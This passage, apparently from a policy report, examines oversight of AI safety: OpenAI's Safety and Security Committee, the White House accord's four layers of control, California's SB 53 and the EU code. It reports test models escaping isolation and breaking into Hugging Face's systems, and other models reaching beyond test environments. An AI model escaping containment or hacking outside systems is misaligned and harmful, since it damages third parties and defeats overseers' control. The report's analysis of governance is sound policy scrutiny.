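In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reportedly took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, so managers couldn't have told the committee about the breach immediately.

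There had been earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's account, as quoted by Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The advice and the decision to resume were both about safety, but the campaigners could not establish whether anyone told the committee about either, or about previous failures to contain models.

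The published rules don't clearly entitle the committee to hear about problems such as a worrying test result. Under the memorandum, Kolter receives the information that the company's directors receive, so that clause doesn't entitle him to results that managers keep from the directors. Blue Bell's directors also depended on what managers told them, and managers left the listeria tests out of their reports to the board. In 2024 OpenAI promised the committee regular reports and contact with the safety teams, but it didn't announce a duty to report incidents. The unpublished contract may contain one.

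Internal testing appears to fall within the committee's general scope. The 2024 consent, in the one phrase that the California Attorney General quotes, covers "safety and security processes and practices" for both developing and deploying models, and testing an unreleased model is part of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also describes safety work that starts well before release, including the containment of models during research.

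The committee's specific powers are less clear. Most of what OpenAI has published about them concerns releases, and halting a release would not have stopped an internal test. The power to require "mitigation measures" is broader and could include ordering managers to end a test. The approval right might also cover a decision to resume one. On the most natural reading, the committee could have intervened if it had known about the test, but no published rule required OpenAI to ask the committee first. Axon's promise to consult its board before "launching" products left a similar gap.

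The committee's role after the breach is better documented. OpenAI (2026) announced a review involving outside advisers, "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", and a spokesperson repeated this to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings the same day.

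Having outsiders examine the models' behaviour made the review more credible, but it did not satisfy two members of Congress. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Representative Casar told the company that its answers were insufficient because it had not released the logs he wanted. OpenAI had some reason for caution, since a full account of an attack can help other attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to the dates on which managers briefed the committee.

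Putting the committee in charge of the review also created a conflict, because if members had heard about the earlier warnings, they were overseeing an inquiry into their own response. Otherwise, the inquiry needed to explain why the company had kept its main safety reviewers uninformed.

### What "safety and security" covers

The memorandum repeatedly uses the phrase "safety and security" without defining it. Not For Private Gain objects that outsiders therefore can't tell what the committee has a right to approve, and calls on OpenAI to publish the relevant parts of the contract.

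Kolter interprets the committee's mandate broadly. He told O'Brien that the committee was concerned with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including cyberattacks, biological weapons and the effects of chatbots on mental health. That is reassuring while he is chair, but his successors aren't bound by what he said in an interview.

The definition of a safety issue matters for the directors too, because they can't consider investors' profits on safety issues but can on other matters. Suppose OpenAI finds that a new chatbot keeps lonely people talking for many hours a day. The directors can't consider the revenue if this is a safety issue, but they can if managers classify it as product design. Whoever classifies the issue therefore has a good deal of control over the result.

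OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the contract and the 2024 consent. The company did not respond when CalMatters asked for more details about how it would protect the foundation's independence.

### Part-time members and the company's staff

The critics also worry that the committee lacks the time and people to do its job. All its members are part-time directors. When OpenAI announced the 2024 line-up, Kolter was running a university department and D'Angelo the question-and-answer site Quora. Part-time membership is normal for a review body. Members of trial monitoring committees usually have other jobs too, but a statistician prepares their figures, so whether OpenAI's committee can do its job depends heavily on who does the equivalent work for it.

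Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI's side can point to Kolter's testimony that the company has several safety teams and about 200 people working on safety, as reported by Lopatto and Field. These employees could give the committee plenty of expertise, but they work for the company it reviews.

The foundation had no full-time employees until recently. Altman testified that this was because its wealth was in shares it couldn't easily sell, so it had lacked the means to make grants, the Daily Journal reported. This reasonably explains slow grant-making, but it doesn't explain a lack of oversight staff after October 2025, because the memorandum obliges the company to provide the employees and services the foundation reasonably needs, without charge.

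If the two sides can't agree on what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The written mandate does provide for staff, which weakens one version of the critics' complaint. If the committee has none, the foundation's directors apparently haven't insisted on any. Nine of the ten directors in early September 2026 also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people would have made and received that demand.

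Some testimony suggests that they didn't see oversight as the foundation's main work. Musk's lawyer told the jury that the foundation's employees mostly dealt with grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. That was a partisan argument, but Taylor, who chairs both boards, had himself called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", according to the transcript quoted by the campaigners.

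The committee relies on OpenAI's employees, so staff changes affect what it can learn. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

That autumn, three dismissed safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the July incident. They argued that the handling of their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak openly. The three denied being the source of a leak to the press. The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, but the committee has good reason to find out whether they are right, because frightened employees are less likely to bring it bad news.

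Outside assessors could reduce this dependence. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. The assessors would help the committee most if they could report their findings to it without going through managers.

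Paul Christiano, who has long experience in AI safety and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, also joined the foundation's board and the committee in September. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, so a company looking for a compliant reviewer would be unlikely to choose him.

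Christiano's arrival bears on another of the critics' complaints. Delaware required that, by late October 2026, at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, not sit on the company's board. Kolter was the only such director when the campaigners published their report. If Christiano serves only on the foundation's board, OpenAI has met Delaware's condition. California's version requires a "current" director of the foundation in addition to Kolter, and a strict reader might argue that a newcomer doesn't count.

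### The first annual report

The memorandum also requires the company to publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. If the year runs from the restructuring, the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain had found none by early September. On 10 November, the most recent entries in OpenAI's *Safety*, a list of the company's announcements, didn't include one either. OpenAI could have published the report elsewhere, so it may still have met the deadline.

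Even if the report is published on time, it might reveal little about the committee, because the company writes it and the memorandum doesn't require it to mention the committee's decisions, staff or requests for information. The campaigners want it to cover all of these, as well as what the committee knew before the July incident.

California's attorney general can also find out about the safety committee through regular meetings. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. Neither meeting has to include the safety committee, so his officials would need to ask about it.

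The public may learn more from OpenAI's planned stock market listing, which its finance chief expects in 2027 or sooner. Anthropic's filing revealed a good deal about the powers of its trust, and OpenAI's could likewise reveal more about the committee's contract.

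## Duties set by governments: the White House accord, California's law and the EU code

The agreements with California and Delaware bind only OpenAI. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia made broader but much weaker promises by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments.

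California already had a law on the safety of advanced AI, and the European Union had a code of practice. Like the White House accord, they deal with how a company should organise its safety oversight, but none of the three sets the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

### The accord's four layers

The accord is about a page long, plus signatures. It asks for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) summarised in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

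1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
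4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer resembles an audit committee, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may already satisfy it. But the accord's test is much weaker than a financial audit. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". Because the company decides what the controls are intended to do, a weak control that works as designed would pass. A financial auditor, by contrast, checks accounts against national standards that the company didn't write.

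The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) listed the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By then the signatories included SpaceX, which owns xAI.

| What each company agreed to do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
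| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Settle minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent board committee for a review of compliance | 31 January 2027 |

### Hiring reviewers before writing their standards

If the companies use all the time they have, they will finish the standards for the controls a month after hiring the people who check those controls.

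This order is practical because it is much easier to object to a standard while it is still a draft. Suppose a company's draft requires that its model never break into an outside system, and the company wants to treat 300 clean test runs as proof. An auditor could point out that a model that breaks out in 1% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A 1% failure rate would be alarming in a model that people run millions of times a day.

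The heart drug trial offers some evidence for this, because its monitoring board was appointed early enough to add a boundary for harm before the first patient enrolled.

But that board was also working before there were any results. The AI companies have been testing and selling their models for years, so they know roughly which standards those models would pass. They therefore can't make the kind of blind commitment that worked in Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring experiment, at least for current models. They could still make one for future models if they kept the standards unchanged.

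The auditor could also have a conflict of interest. The company hires and presumably pays the auditor, who might help write the standards in January and then assess the company against them in the spring. The auditor would then partly be checking their own work. American law bars a company's financial auditor from designing its accounting systems for much the same reason.

It isn't clear whether all six companies will share the same standards. Mascellino reports that they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but the December commitment is to "minimum internal standards", which could differ between companies. A common standard would be harder for one company to weaken before a launch, but it could require only what all six already do.

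Hiring reviewers first is therefore reasonable if someone other than the companies helps set the standards. The December commitments, as reported, don't give any regulator a power like the FDA's to ask for a monitoring committee's charter in advance.

The board committee's deadline creates a smaller problem. If the committee meets on 31 January, the standards may be only hours old. The directors could confirm that the company has formed a team and hired an auditor, but they would have almost no evidence on whether the controls work. In the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to hire the auditor but only "aim" to hold the meeting.

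### Who checks the companies

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead the public about their conduct.

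Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that one signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", and that another, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters much the same. The accord's text also refers vaguely to possible future laws. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered the framework a positive step in many ways but thought it left open other questions about governing advanced AI. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center was much more critical, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

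Within each company, the board committee is supposed to check compliance. Outside the companies, the job falls mainly to the task force. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, runs a working group on the accord with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Another member is building a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. In October the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes, but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

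The task force has had to settle its own mandate quickly. It adopted its charter at that meeting, on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The period ends on 12 February 2027, 12 days after the companies' standards are due, so the companies could finish their standards before the government has decided what it wants from them. The task force could still ask for changes, but by then the companies would have built their controls around the standards.

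Officials with technical knowledge could help judge the standards. The Commerce Department has a centre for AI safety and standards, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is supposed to be independent. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Trump has presented the accord as proof that the industry can govern itself, so the White House has some interest in finding that the companies are keeping their promises.

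Several important details remain open:

- The controls must cover "critical areas", but Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that nobody has defined these. The September text gives examples, such as cybersecurity, without a complete list.
- There is a date for hiring an auditor but none for finishing an audit.
- The companies must have standards by the end of January, but no date applies to putting the safeguards fully into practice.
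- The four layers send the auditor's findings to the board committee, with no requirement to publish them.

The lack of publication matters most for accountability. If a company's auditor finds a serious fault and the directors do nothing, the public may never learn about either.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must write and publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and follow it.

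SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out its own processes, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The law doesn't require a board committee, a safety team or an outside auditor. A company could comply by describing either an oversight committee with real powers or a single manager who uses a checklist. An earlier version of the bill would have made large developers hire independent auditors from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

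The law does require some information to reach the board. Large developers must give employees who work on serious safety risks a way to report concerns anonymously, and must share those reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly. A report accusing an officer or director of wrongdoing doesn't go to that person. Blue Bell had no such rule, and nobody told its directors about the listeria tests.

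California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. Each fine would be at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so the publicity may worry companies more. Still, unlike the White House accord, SB 53 lets an outsider check a company's conduct against a published duty and penalize a breach.

Congress could override the law and has considered overriding state AI rules before, but Duball reported at the end of September that it remained at an impasse over AI legislation. By then, the law had also come up in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, as part of an argument that a model's autonomy does not excuse the company, though only the attorney general can seek the law's own penalties.

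### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which the EU's AI Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Signing is voluntary, but developers must comply with the act either way. Signatories can show that they comply by following the code, while companies that don't sign have to show it some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

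The chapter covers oversight in far more detail than SB 53 does. Signatories must define who is responsible for four jobs: overseeing how the company manages systemic risk, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. They must also give those people enough resources.

The chapter then describes an arrangement that the Commission will presume to be good enough. A committee of the company's supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent council or board is responsible for oversight. A senior executive who does not run research or product development supports and monitors the work, and an internal audit function or its equivalent helps provide assurance. Smaller companies can assign oversight to a single director.

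This is a fairly complete list of who should do what, but it leaves the committee's powers to the company, including whether the committee can stop a release, as OpenAI's can. Companies also write their own criteria for acceptable risk, although the code requires them to define measurable risk levels and assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so officials can object to weak criteria even if the public sees only a summary.

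The act's duties for these developers have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | White House accord | SB 53 | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board-level oversight | An independent board committee | None required, but directors receive staff concerns | A board committee or independent body satisfies the code |
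| Outside assessment | An auditor or evaluator | The framework must describe any use of third parties | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and external assurance where appropriate |
| Who writes the criteria | The companies | Each company, on topics set by law | Each company, within requirements set by the code |
| Penalty for departing from them | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines under the AI Act |
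| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary, with its first deadlines on 31 December | In force since January 2026 | Voluntary to sign, with the underlying duties enforceable since August 2026 |

### Whether enforcement makes promises narrower

A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to promise less, since weaker promises carry a lower risk of fines. Its lawyers may replace "we will not release" with "we will consider whether to release", or make the rule depend on conditions that are rarely met.

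An early dispute under SB 53 suggests how this could happen. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as having high cybersecurity capability. A watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which the company's published framework appeared to require. OpenAI denied any violation. According to Fortune, the company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act on its own for long periods, which it didn't think this model had. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and planned to clarify it.

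OpenAI may well have meant this from the start, and correcting an unclear sentence is normally good. But the correction would leave the company with a narrower duty than its critics had read in the text, and OpenAI explained the narrower meaning when it had a model it wanted to release. One dispute isn't enough to establish that the law caused the change. OpenAI had revised its framework before SB 53 existed, and companies have other reasons to loosen commitments, such as competition.

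SB 53 puts some limits on this. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so readers can see what it has dropped. But a company could apparently loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and explain the change nearly a month later. Requiring publication before the release would let outsiders object while the company could still reconsider.

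Every company that signs the EU code has to assess the same four dangers, which makes it harder to narrow a promise by leaving one out. A company can still set lenient limits for each danger. To prevent this, officials at the AI Office would need to know enough about the models to judge whether a limit is cautious or just convenient for the company.
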